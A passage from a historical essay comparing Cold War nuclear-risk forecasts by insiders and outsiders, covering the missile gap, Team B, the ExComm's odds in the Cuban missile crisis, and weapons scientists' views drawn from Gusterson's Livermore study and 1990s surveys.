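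The photographs also showed about 50 fixed sites for medium-range missiles, with some 200 launch pads, in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. The Soviet Union did have a large missile force, so its boasts had some basis. But they gave a false idea of the threat to American cities, because most of the missiles could reach only Europe and other neighboring regions.

The Air Force's intelligence chief had the same evidence but put the number at about 50, rising to 250 by mid-1963. Better information had lowered his estimate from at least 120 in June, but he still disagreed with the others.

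John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was losing the missile race. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* reproduces a secret White House recording in which his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, later told him that the missile gap was a "myth" that had done "great harm."

### Ellsberg and the "wrong problem"

The new count changed Daniel Ellsberg's view of his own work. In his memoir, which Mecklin quotes, he writes that he and his RAND colleagues had been working "conscientiously, obsessively, on a wrong problem." They had concentrated on deterring a surprise attack by missiles that hardly existed. He thinks that in doing so they neglected the danger from the arms race itself and helped make it worse.

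RAND is a clearer example than the Gaither Committee of the harm partial access can do. Its analysts had seen enough classified material to think they knew the threat, but not the photographs that refuted it. People who routinely work with secrets have little reason to suspect that more highly classified evidence contradicts them. A careful outsider might have been more aware of how little anyone knew.

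Ellsberg's verdict is fair for 1961, because four ICBMs could not have destroyed the American bomber force. It is less convincing for later years. The Soviet Union had more than 200 ICBMs by the mid-1960s, and its medium-range missiles already threatened the overseas bases that RAND worried about. Protecting bombers and building missiles that can survive an attack takes years. A planner who knew the true count in 1959 could reasonably have wanted to start that work, though with much less urgency and expense.

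### When the estimates were too low

Insiders exaggerated Soviet missile strength during the missile gap, but Garthoff's review of the estimates shows that they also made large underestimates.

| Soviet weapon | American forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (made 1955–57) | No more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Refueling tankers | 850 by 1959 (made 1954) | About 70 |
| Medium jet bombers | About 700 by 1958 (made 1954–57) | More than twice as many by 1960 |
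| Launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles | 250 from mid-1961 (made 1960) | 709 in 1964 |

The agencies expected too many weapons that could reach the United States and too few that could reach only Europe and Asia. Garthoff attributes this to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent shares one's own priorities. American analysts thought of Europe as a secondary theater, but Soviet leaders did not, because NATO's nuclear forces were close to their territory.

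In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned in 1959 that American bombers were vulnerable, published "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" in *Foreign Policy*. The article compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defense secretaries had published since the early 1960s with the numbers the Soviet Union later deployed. Wohlstetter found that the forecasts had often been too low. This contradicted the popular theory that American officials drove the arms race by repeatedly exaggerating the threat and building too many weapons in response.

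The declassified record supports him on ICBMs. *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) reported no evidence that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. That seemed right at first, as the Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers until 1965. But the Soviet Union then built more than 200 a year and had 1,527 by October 1972, according to *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). Pulcini writes that the agencies raised their forecasts sharply in 1967 and again in 1969 as the number of sites grew.

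These later analysts had excellent photographs, and their near-term forecasts were good. One State Department document from this period gives an estimate of 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, which was almost exactly right. Its forecast of 250 to 350 for mid-1965 was too high, so even in Wohlstetter's decade the errors were not all in the same direction. Soviet crews took about 18 months or more to build a launch complex, and satellites could photograph the work. Forecasting missile numbers further ahead again meant predicting what Soviet leaders would decide. The agencies had recognized this in September 1961, when they wrote that the leaders had quite possibly not yet decided about the mid-1960s.

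Wohlstetter's critics reply that he chose a convenient measure. In Arms Control Today's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Paul S. Warnke points out that the Johnson and Nixon administrations regularly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and their ability to carry several warheads. The United States was also well ahead in warheads, because it had begun to put several on each missile. Gregory Jones, who worked with Wohlstetter for more than 20 years, answers that Wohlstetter wanted to establish the facts, never said that American spending was too low, and favored cutting both sides' forces to equal, lower totals.

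Warnke is right that missile quality matters. The most heated dispute of those years was over the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that the SS-9 had, or would soon have, warheads that could each hit a separate target. The office that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates disagreed and held to its view under heavy White House pressure, although it softened the wording in 1969. The SS-9 never carried such warheads. So in the late 1960s American officials could underestimate the number of Soviet missiles while overestimating what each one could do.

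Wohlstetter's result also depended on his starting date. He counted forecasts from 1962 onward, which left out the missile gap, the worst overestimate of the period. And because officials forecast the same missiles year after year, one failure to foresee the Soviet buildup produced many wrong numbers. His evidence refutes the claim that insiders always overestimated Soviet missile strength, but it does not show that they usually underestimated it.

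### Team B

Wohlstetter's article encouraged people who already thought the CIA was complacent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the same body that later reviewed the 1983 war scare, wanted outsiders to write a rival estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA's director, William Colby, talked President Ford out of it in 1975, but Ford gave in in 1976, when he faced a challenge from the right of his own party. The new director, George Bush, gave a group of critics called Team B the same secret information that the CIA's analysts had.

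Team B's members included Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia; Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68; and Daniel Graham, who had recently headed the Defense Intelligence Agency. They count as insiders because they had access to the classified files, although they did not write the official estimates.

Team B delivered its report in December 1976, and its main claims have fared differently.

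- **Missile numbers.** Team B said that the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. This was true, and satellite photographs had already shown it.
- **Accuracy.** It also said that Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, tested American fears of this period against Soviet evidence. He found that American estimates in the late 1970s and early 1980s greatly overstated the missiles' accuracy, and that the Soviet Union did not deploy missiles as accurate as Washington feared until 1988.
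- **Soviet aims.** Team B said that Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a first strike, and could then use the threat as blackmail. Podvig concludes that the buildup came mainly from the inertia of the Soviet arms industry and the lack of anyone able to restrain it, though he adds that Soviet leaders did want an advantage, or at least parity.
- **Soviet doctrine.** It said that Soviet strategists rejected mutual assured destruction, the American idea that peace depends on each side being able to destroy the other. This was partly right, since the Soviet military did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came. But a later study that drew on interviews with former Soviet officials found that their models assumed that NATO would strike first, and that American analysts had underestimated how far the leadership was deterred (History News Network summarizes the findings).

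Team B also criticized the method behind the official estimates, saying that the CIA relied too heavily on things it could count and paid too little attention to what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. Team B argued in its report, which *From the Archive* (2025) reprints in part, that these flaws persisted even when different people drafted the estimates. This was a reasonable complaint after the mirror-imaging of the 1950s and the missed buildup of the 1960s. But intentions remained hard to judge even when analysts paid more attention to them. Team B replaced the assumption that Soviet planners thought like Americans with the assumption that they meant what their most aggressive military writers said.

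Pipes (1986) defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B*. He cited a senior American official who had recently said that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved to be impeached. To Pipes, this showed that Washington had abandoned mutual assured destruction too. But the example also weakens Team B's case. If American officials could prepare to prevail without intending to start a war, so could Soviet ones, and Soviet preparations were poor evidence of a plan to attack.

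*The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, calls Team B "an unmitigated disaster" that was wrong in almost every way. That verdict is too harsh on Team B's criticism of method, but about right on accuracy and first-strike aims. Podvig writes that Team B also influenced the official analysts, whose later estimates adopted its darker view and described a Soviet goal of being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war."

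Team B and the CIA had the same files, so access to secrets can't explain why they disagreed. Intelligence officers complained that one look at raw material could not replace years of following the subject, and inexperience may account for some of Team B's mistakes. The choice of members probably mattered more. Several were already well-known opponents of arms control talks with Moscow, and reading the files did not change their views. Nobody gave the same files to a group of arms control supporters, who might also have found support for their own views.

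## The odds of war given in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 President Kennedy's advisers had 13 days to judge how close the country was to war. On 14 October an American U-2 photographed sites in Cuba for Soviet missiles, some of which could reach New Orleans. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and ordered the navy to stop further arms shipments. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy secretly taped meetings of the ExComm, the group that advised him, so we can compare what its members said about the danger at the time with what they said later.

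### The September estimate

Four weeks before the photographs, the American intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. They knew that Soviet ships were delivering anti-aircraft missiles, patrol boats and fighters. In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), dated 19 September, they concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, and must realize that an offensive base might provoke one. They thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or short-range missiles. They judged that longer-range missiles would give Moscow "considerable military advantage," but they thought a submarine base was more likely and considered either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date."

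Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, had long wanted such judgments to include numbers, but this one's conclusions contain none. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, published in a secret CIA journal, Kent (1964) defended the estimate and described the evidence as thin. The CIA's inspector general found eight reports that might have pointed to offensive weapons, out of more than a thousand from people in Cuba in the six months before 14 October. Kent thought two or three of those eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong.

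Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Khrushchev had been cautious in earlier crises, and they assumed he knew how angry Americans were about Castro. They missed his decision to put missiles in Cuba, Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." Kent took some comfort that the analysts, unlike Khrushchev, had judged the American reaction correctly.

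Kent's defense offers little comfort, because the agencies' job was to forecast what Khrushchev would do, including any mistakes. Smith (2007) points out in *The Perils of Analysis*, a later critique in the same journal, that Khrushchev expected working missiles to deter the United States from acting once it discovered them. The analysts apparently never considered this. Kent also gives no sign that they tested their assumption about what Moscow knew of American feeling. The CIA's 1958 review of its own record had already found that its estimators resisted the idea that Soviet policy might change.

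### McCone's dissent

John McCone, the CIA's director, thought the missiles were coming. His chronology, *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31*, begins on 10 August, when he told senior officials that unidentified cargo arriving in Cuba might include medium-range missiles, though he also suggested it might be electronic equipment for use against the American launch site at Cape Canaveral. On 29 August a U-2 photographed anti-aircraft missile sites under construction. McCone, by then on honeymoon in France, argued his case in cables to his deputy. On 10 September he wrote that such expensive defenses made little sense unless their purpose was "insuring secrecy of some offensive capability" to follow. The day after the estimate came out, he objected that a base in Cuba would strengthen Moscow's position in every other dispute, so the Soviets "might take an unexpected risk."

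He had no better information than the analysts. According to the State Department, he learned about the anti-aircraft sites from his deputy's daily cables, and the analysts considered his explanation and rejected it. He had a better argument, but it was less conclusive than the outcome makes it look. Suppose an analyst began with a 5% chance that missiles were coming. Heavy air defenses would be almost certain if they were, and perhaps 30% likely if Moscow only wanted to protect Castro. Seeing the defenses should then have raised her estimate to about 15%, which still means that missiles were unlikely.

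McCone also expected the air defenses to keep American planes away. They helped to hide the missiles without firing a shot, because the delay in finding them came largely from American caution. Two incidents involving U-2s elsewhere in early September had made Secretary of State Dean Rusk afraid of losing one over Cuba, so officials restricted the flights to the coast and a few short crossings. On 4 October McCone complained that nobody had photographed western Cuba for more than a month. Five days later, officials approved the U-2 flight that found the missiles on 14 October, which met no resistance.

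The September cables are firm evidence because McCone wrote them before anyone knew the answer. His memo is a weaker source for what he said in August, because he assembled its chronology after the photographs had proved him right. *Photo Gap Delayed Discovery*, a CIA account, reports that Kent called McCone's view an "intuitive guess" and thought the other agencies and most of Kennedy's advisers would have opposed McCone even if he had been in Washington. According to one scholarly study that Smith quotes, McCone's dissent "holds no interesting general lesson."

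McCone's correct guess gave him a reason to demand flights to photograph Cuba, though one correct guess does not prove good judgment. An official who put the chance of missiles at 15% should have wanted those flights almost as much as one who put it at 60%.

### What the advisers said the odds were

Once the crisis was over, members of the ExComm gave very different accounts of how dangerous it had been.

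| Person | Risk they described | Of what | When they said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | "Between one out of three and even" | The Soviet Union going to war | After the crisis; published in 1965 |
| Robert McNamara, defense secretary | Feared he might not live another week; gave no odds | War | 1983 and 1986 |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | About 1 in 100 | Nuclear war | In print by 1997 |
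| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | No "real risk" | A nuclear exchange | In print by 1989 |
| Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Confident there would be none; gave no odds | A Soviet military response to American action | 1983 |
| Paul Nitze, assistant defense secretary | Confident there would be none | A Soviet military response to American action | 1987 |

*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) cites Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen for Kennedy's odds and also reports the confidence of Dillon, Taylor and Nitze. Bundy's figure appears in a 1997 review by the director of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. The review gives no date for his estimate. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) quotes Dillon and gives McNamara's recollection that he "might never live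 to see another Saturday night."

Nitze is harder to classify. *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the blogger Milan, quotes a passage from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir that mentions "Nitze's one in ten." Ellsberg does not explain in the passage when Nitze said this or exactly what he meant. If Nitze meant the odds of nuclear war, his estimate was ten times Bundy's, and he should not be grouped with Dillon.

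Kennedy was apparently giving the odds of war and Bundy the odds of nuclear war. This may partly explain why Kennedy's odds were 33 to 50 times as high, although the two men had worked side by side through the crisis. Later writers often miss the difference. The National Security Archive's review and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), for example, both describe Kennedy's odds as the odds of nuclear war.

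The two estimates agree if only 2% or 3% of the wars Kennedy had in mind would have turned nuclear. If half of them would have, his odds imply a 17% to 25% chance of nuclear war, still at least 17 times Bundy's figure. Few people in 1962 would have chosen a number as low as 3%. Khrushchev had just told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in a public letter, that a war would be thermonuclear "from the very first hour." Bundy was more hopeful than most that leaders could stop a nuclear war after the first few weapons. In 1989 he questioned the assumption that both sides would then turn to their full war plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*. The difference between the chance of war and the chance of nuclear war therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between the two estimates.

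All these people also knew how the crisis had ended when they gave their opinions. Kennedy's odds are the earliest, and they made his success look more impressive. Dillon, Taylor and Nitze had favored stronger military action, which would have been reckless if the risk was high. McNamara and Bundy spent part of the 1980s warning the public against nuclear brinkmanship. A high figure would have helped that campaign, so Bundy's low one is a little more likely to be what he believed.

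### What the tapes add

The tapes of 27 October, the tensest day, contain no odds like these. That day a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, and Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Yet Welch and Blight found only one passage about how fighting might grow into a major war, and none about how to stop such a war. The advisers spent most of their time on the missiles in Turkey. Welch and Blight conclude that Kennedy and his closest advisers were highly confident of avoiding a serious clash.

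Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, draws a less flattering conclusion from the recorded meetings. He thinks the group was unrealistically confident that it could manage events, and ignored obvious dangers such as a mistaken or unauthorized launch. His reading seems more plausible for the group as a whole. People may not discuss how to end a war because they are confident of avoiding it, but they may also be exhausted, short of time and without a good answer. McNamara thought aloud that day about how to keep a war limited, but does not seem to have believed he had found a way.

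Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, later wrote that after he met the Soviet ambassador that evening, "the expectation was a military confrontation by Tuesday." Even this forecast of fighting, which could have meant an air strike on Cuba, was wrong, because Khrushchev gave way the next morning.

Participants also seem to have remembered the quarrel as fiercer than it was. Sorensen recalled a "rancorous" meeting that Saturday night, in which supporters of an air strike were gaining ground. The available tapes contain no shouting, and Dillon, Nitze and Taylor say little on them. Men who remembered a fierce argument could easily have remembered their own positions as more extreme than they were. Their recollections are therefore poor evidence of the exact odds they would have given on 27 October, although the broad disagreement was probably real.

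### Superiority and control

The size of the American arsenal was one source of disagreement. According to Bernstein, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000. In a first salvo, the Americans could have launched about 3,000 and the Soviets about 250. Dillon, Nitze and Taylor concluded that Khrushchev would not dare respond even if American planes bombed his missiles in Cuba, because he would lose any war that followed.

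Bundy also thought the risk was small, but for a different reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that both leaders were painfully aware of what a nuclear war would do. On that view, 250 weapons were enough to frighten Washington. Two people who put the chance of nuclear war near zero could therefore disagree about bombing Cuba, because Dillon's reason implied that the United States could attack safely and Bundy's did not. Bundy thought that even a "very small" risk of nuclear war could be "much too large for comfort."

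McNamara mostly feared a loss of control. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* says he worried that a panicky Soviet second lieutenant might launch a weapon without orders. American superiority would do little to deter such a man, and Khrushchev might not be able to restrain him in time. Dillon and McNamara thus disagreed partly about whose decisions mattered, and a more accurate count of Soviet missiles could not have settled that. The Americans believed that Moscow had about 75 intercontinental missiles, when it probably had between 20 and 44. Bundy did not fundamentally change his view when he learned how weak the Soviet missile force had been.

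The ExComm members also did not all know the same secrets. Kennedy was prepared to trade the missiles in Turkey if he had to, and he arranged privately with Rusk for the head of the United Nations to propose the trade publicly. Rusk believed that only he, Kennedy and the intermediary knew about this arrangement. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would soon be removed, but only about half of the president's main advisers learned of the deal. Taylor and Nitze were not told about the meeting.

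Anyone estimating the chance of war needed to know how much Kennedy would concede to avoid it. Welch and Blight think the chance of the Americans going to war was "next to zero," because Kennedy would have accepted the trade first. That is probably too confident. They admit that he might have had to attack anti-aircraft sites to protect his reconnaissance planes, and on the tapes even cautious advisers were willing to do so. McNamara proposed a strike the next day on the site that had shot down the U-2. Such a strike could have killed Soviet crews whether or not Kennedy wanted a war.

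The ExComm member with the best reputation as a forecaster was Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. He argued that Khrushchev might settle for an American promise not to invade Cuba, and he persuaded a doubtful Kennedy to try it. Thompson's advantage was his long experience of Soviet leaders, which secret reports could not supply. His success is still hard to judge as a forecast, because Khrushchev also received the private assurance about Turkey, and the promise alone might not have been enough.

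### Outside the room

Gallup surveyed Americans by telephone on 23 October, the day after Kennedy's speech and four days before the worst of the crisis. About 84% of those who knew of the situation supported the blockade, and roughly one in five people expected it to lead to a third world war. That figure is a share of people, not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the advisers' odds, but it suggests that most Americans did not expect the blockade to end in world war. A former student protester, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists 50 years later, remembers being anxious and thinks the demonstrators would have been "paralytically scared" if they had known how close the danger was. One person's memory can't represent the public, but it suggests that not having secret information may have made the week easier to bear.

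Some outsiders saw the likely settlement. On 25 October the columnist Walter Lippmann proposed in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. He could see from public facts alone that the two deployments looked alike. Many ExComm members opposed the trade two days later, but Kennedy secretly agreed to one much like it. Because the agreement stayed secret for about 25 years, outsiders wrongly concluded that Kennedy had won by refusing to bargain.

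### What none of them knew

Kennedy and his advisers made their judgments without complete information, including some facts about their own forces. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles, sent the order for a very high state of alert without encoding it, apparently so that Soviet listeners would hear it. McNamara found out at a conference in 1987, according to Welch and Blight. During the crisis the Air Force also test-launched a long-range missile from California, which a Soviet observer might have mistaken for the start of an attack.

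They knew even less about Soviet forces.

Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons for use in battle. About 100 of them were in Cuba, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, and the local Soviet commander could have fired them without any code from Moscow. That did not mean he had permission to fire them, but an officer whose troops were being overrun might not have waited for it.

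This fact matters most to the chance that an American invasion would have led to nuclear war. If there was a 10% chance of an invasion and a 50% chance that Soviet troops would have answered it with nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war from this route alone was 5%. If Kennedy was very unlikely to invade, the risk from this route was very small. The weapons are therefore strong evidence against Dillon's confidence that the United States could safely attack, but much weaker evidence against Bundy's confidence that Kennedy would avoid attacking.

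An American intelligence paper of 11 September, which McCone attached to his chronology, listed at least 1,700 Soviet military personnel who had arrived in Cuba in midsummer, more than 1,000 who had arrived since, and about 500 technicians already there, or roughly 3,200 in total. Soviet and Russian accounts since the late 1980s put the final force at more than 40,000. Many arrived after the September count, but American estimates remained far too low throughout the crisis. An invasion would have meant a large battle with the Soviet army, and Khrushchev would have found thousands of Soviet deaths much harder to ignore than the loss of some missiles.

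American destroyers hunted Soviet submarines near the blockade line and tried to force them to the surface. According to Hellman, three of those submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo, and Americans learned this only about 40 years later. Some crew members said one captain ordered his torpedo armed. In Ellsberg's version, one officer overruled two others who were ready to use it.

The submarines did carry the torpedoes, but the story of the order is less certain. It depends heavily on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard the submarine B-59, and other Soviet submariners have doubted parts of it. Historians also disagree about whether the captain gave a serious order or briefly lost his temper. Hellman and Bernstein both hedge: Hellman writes that the submarine "is alleged" to have come close to firing, and Bernstein says "apparently."

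If the story about the submarines' torpedoes is roughly true, it matters more than the tactical weapons on land, because the danger arose without an invasion. Kennedy had chosen the blockade as the safer alternative to an attack, but it put the submarines in danger. The tactical weapons undermine the case for bombing or invading Cuba, but the torpedoes suggest that the blockade was also riskier than its supporters knew.

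Some of what came out later was more reassuring. Castro had urged Khrushchev to use the missiles rather than lose them, which seems to have alarmed Khrushchev and may have made him more eager to settle. There was also evidence that Kennedy was willing to trade. Overall, later discoveries raised the estimated risk of accidents and local decisions, but lowered the estimated risk that either leader would choose to fight.

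### Was it luck?

Hellman now puts the chance that a crisis like this one would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%, and argues that humanity would have little chance of surviving ten of them. If the chance of war were exactly 10% each time, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35%. It would be 90% at Bundy's estimate of 1%, and less than 2% at one in three. The peaceful end of the Cuban crisis is only weak evidence for the 1% estimate over the one-in-three estimate, because peace was only about 1.5 times as likely under the first as under the second.

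The near misses might outweigh that small advantage. Suppose a crisis was three times as likely to produce an order to arm a nuclear torpedo and still end without war if the pessimist was right about the danger than if the optimist was. If the captain gave such an order, the evidence as a whole would then favor the pessimist by 3 to 1. If he never gave it, the optimist keeps the advantage. The comparison therefore depends heavily on a few men's memories of what happened in a submarine decades earlier.

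The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017) that people overestimate how well governments can control nuclear crises, partly because they credit peaceful endings to good management in hindsight. By luck he means whatever contributed to the outcome that the leaders' control cannot explain. The journalist Michael Dobbs similarly thinks the real danger came from unpredictable events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, finds that recent histories tend to describe both a near-catastrophe and a "lucky draw." McNamara came to agree, saying after he retired that the two leaders had been "lucky as well as wise." He concluded that governments must avoid such crises because they cannot manage them.

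The best argument against high odds is that the leaders were working hard to prevent a war. When a missile brought down a U-2, Kennedy put off retaliating. Khrushchev kept his ships away from the blockade line and withdrew his missiles before Kennedy had to decide about an attack. Treating each incident as a coin toss ignores these efforts. An incident that someone stopped is evidence of both the danger and people's ability to contain it. Historians have also searched this crisis for close calls more thoroughly than almost any other event of the Cold War, so the number they have found is partly a result of how hard they looked.

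That reply works well for the U-2 over Cuba, because Kennedy heard about it and chose restraint, but badly for the submarine, because neither leader knew what was happening on board. If another officer did stop the captain, he may have shown excellent judgment, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had not put him there for that reason, and a forecaster in Washington could not have counted on him.

The near misses are therefore strong evidence against Dillon's view that there was no real risk, and moderate evidence against a figure as low as Bundy's. They support Kennedy's odds less than people who quote him usually suppose, because he was estimating the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war, and later evidence suggests that Khrushchev was anxious to avoid war. If the true risk was high, it was mostly because of weapons and officers that Kennedy did not know about.

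## What weapons scientists expected

The scientists who designed American nuclear weapons knew things that most of Kennedy's advisers did not, including how a weapon might go off by mistake. Surveys from the 1990s suggest that staff at the weapons laboratories feared other countries' weapons somewhat more than other Americans did, but feared American weapons much less. Some weapons scientists were very frightened. After Hiroshima, some of the bomb's makers, most famously J. Robert Oppenheimer, also spoke of guilt, which encouraged the idea that the people who built the weapons, as a group, feared nuclear war the most.

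### Four makers of the first bomb

John von Neumann, Edward Teller, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat all worked on the wartime bomb project. Von Neumann and Teller kept their access to classified information. Szilard lost his soon after the war, and Rotblat gave his up when he left the project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb.

| Scientist | Expectation | Date | Access at the time |
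|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | The conflict with Moscow would very probably end in total war | 1951 | Yes |
| Teller | He would be a Soviet prisoner within five years unless America built the hydrogen bomb | 1949 | Yes |
| Szilard | The chances of getting through ten years without war were slim | 1961 | No |
| Rotblat | Any world war would be nuclear; no odds of such a war | 1955 | No |

Von Neumann predicted war in a letter to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, but gave no date. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, in 1950 he favored bombing the Soviet Union at once. Someone who believes war is certain has a reason to start it at a time they choose, so a mistaken forecast like his could have caused the war it predicted.

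According to the recollection of his Los Alamos colleague John Manley, Teller offered his forecast as a bet, which was also a way to argue for the hydrogen bomb. Nobody could have settled the bet, because President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead in January 1950.

Szilard's forecast is the easiest to score. If by a "slim" chance of peace he meant 20%, he gave war an 80% chance, and his Brier score is 0.64. His alarm was not unusual, since he spoke a few months after the Berlin Wall went up, when about half of Americans expected a world war within five years. He acted on it during the Cuban missile crisis by flying to Geneva with his wife.

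Szilard was more careful in predicting how war might start. In *A Political Settlement with Russia*, he thought a sudden massive attack unlikely because neither government wanted all-out war. He expected the danger to last until the two sides reached a political settlement, since a local conflict could draw them both in. RAND's forecasting panel also thought escalation far more likely than a surprise attack.

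Rotblat mostly worked through joint statements. He signed the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and the Pugwash Conference (1957) lists him among the scientists from both sides of the Cold War who unanimously adopted a statement that July. Joint statements are poor records of how likely each signer thought war was, because signers can agree that a war would be terrible while disagreeing about its probability.

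Only two of the three who expected war had access to secret information, so access does not explain their pessimism. They disagreed more about the remedy, since von Neumann and Teller wanted more weapons and Szilard wanted an agreement with Moscow. All four scientists are famous partly for their strong opinions, so they can't represent the thousands who worked in the laboratories.

Weapons scientists rarely put numbers on a catastrophe, but one did so after the Cold War. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* cites 2007 congressional testimony by Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin put the chance of nuclear terrorism against a city at 10% to 20% a year. The chance of no attack in the 19 years since then would have been about 14% at 10% a year, and about 1% at 20% a year.

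### Inside Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson protested against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. He once debated a weapons scientist, and MIT News quotes him as saying the scientist "believed passionately" that his work was honorable rather than dangerous. In 1987 Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, to study the laboratory there, according to the bookseller Better Read's page for his later book, *Nuclear Rites*.

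Yee (1998) explains in a review of *Nuclear Rites* that secrecy kept Hugh Gusterson from watching the scientists work, so he relied on interviews. He also took part in local life, and told Guernica that he went to a different church every Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams.

The scientists Gusterson met generally believed that nuclear weapons prevented war, while the protesters outside the laboratory gates thought the weapons were making war more likely. Politics does not fully explain the difference. *Nuclear Rites* (University of California Press) reports that a number of the scientists were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and President Reagan's policies, and that many were Christians convinced that their work was moral. Gusterson had arrived as an opponent of nuclear weapons, so his report that the scientists were sincere is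 more believable than an admirer's would be.

Gusterson traced much of the weapons scientists' confidence to nuclear tests. Tests posed huge technical problems, and scientists who helped solve them learned from experience that competent people could control these weapons. According to MIT Technology Review, Gusterson thought this sense of mastery extended to the bomb's political and military uses, so that a successful test became a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence.

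If he is right, the scientists were inferring too much from their tests. A successful test is good evidence that physicists can make a weapon do what they intend, but it has almost no bearing on whether a president can control a crisis or a submarine captain will keep his temper. Secrecy rules also made this limitation harder to notice, because scientists could not discuss their work with outsiders or even their families. One woman learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on Gusterson's interview with him. A scientist with doubts could discuss the details only with colleagues, most of whom shared the same assumptions.

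Gusterson did not poll a random sample, so his study is better evidence of how people at Livermore reasoned than of how many trusted deterrence.

### What laboratory staff told pollsters

No comparable survey of laboratory staff from the Cold War seems to exist, but one began about 18 months after the Soviet collapse. In *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*, Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994) put many of the same questions to three random samples between June 1993 and March 1994. They interviewed 1,301 members of the public by telephone and received postal answers from 1,226 technical staff at four national laboratories and 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear weapons policy. They combined the answers into ratings from 0 to 10.

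| Average rating | Laboratory staff | Union of Concerned Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats from abroad | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Risks of managing the American arsenal | 3.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Usefulness of nuclear weapons to the United States | 7.0 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

The figures in the table are ratings, not probabilities. The first row combines war, the spread of weapons and nuclear terrorism. The second covers making, moving and storing the weapons, as well as accidental and unauthorized use. Laboratory staff rated the likelihood of an accidental explosion or unauthorized use about half as high as the other two groups did.

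Laboratory staff were also the most pessimistic about war. About half thought the Soviet collapse had made the United States more likely to fight a nuclear war, compared with about 40% of the public and slightly under a third of the Union's members. But respondents were judging how the risk had changed, not how high it was. Someone who had trusted Cold War deterrence had more reason to worry when the Cold War ended, so the staff's answer fits what Gusterson heard at Livermore. Staff whose budgets were in doubt also had an incentive to see new threats.

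The sample is an imperfect stand-in for weapons scientists. Sandia and Los Alamos work on nuclear weapons, but the other two laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley, normally do not. Livermore declined to take part, and Sandia paid for the research.

Jenkins-Smith and his colleagues suggest that the staff were calm about American weapons because they may have known more about safeguards, or may have held different beliefs to begin with. In both groups of scientists, people who said they knew more about nuclear technology saw less risk in managing the arsenal. With each step up a seven-point scale of knowledge, laboratory staff rated the risk 0.4 points lower and the Union's members rated it 0.16 points lower. But self-reported knowledge explains only a small part of the difference between the groups. At those rates, a Union member who claimed the most knowledge would still rate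 the risk at about 5.5, while a laboratory employee who claimed the least would rate it at about 4.6.

Laboratory staff and Union members who claimed more knowledge disagreed more about the usefulness of nuclear weapons. The more knowledge laboratory staff claimed, the more useful they thought the weapons were, while Union members who claimed more knowledge thought them less useful. It seems that either people on each side interpreted technical facts to fit what they already believed, or the most committed people on each side had studied the subject hardest.

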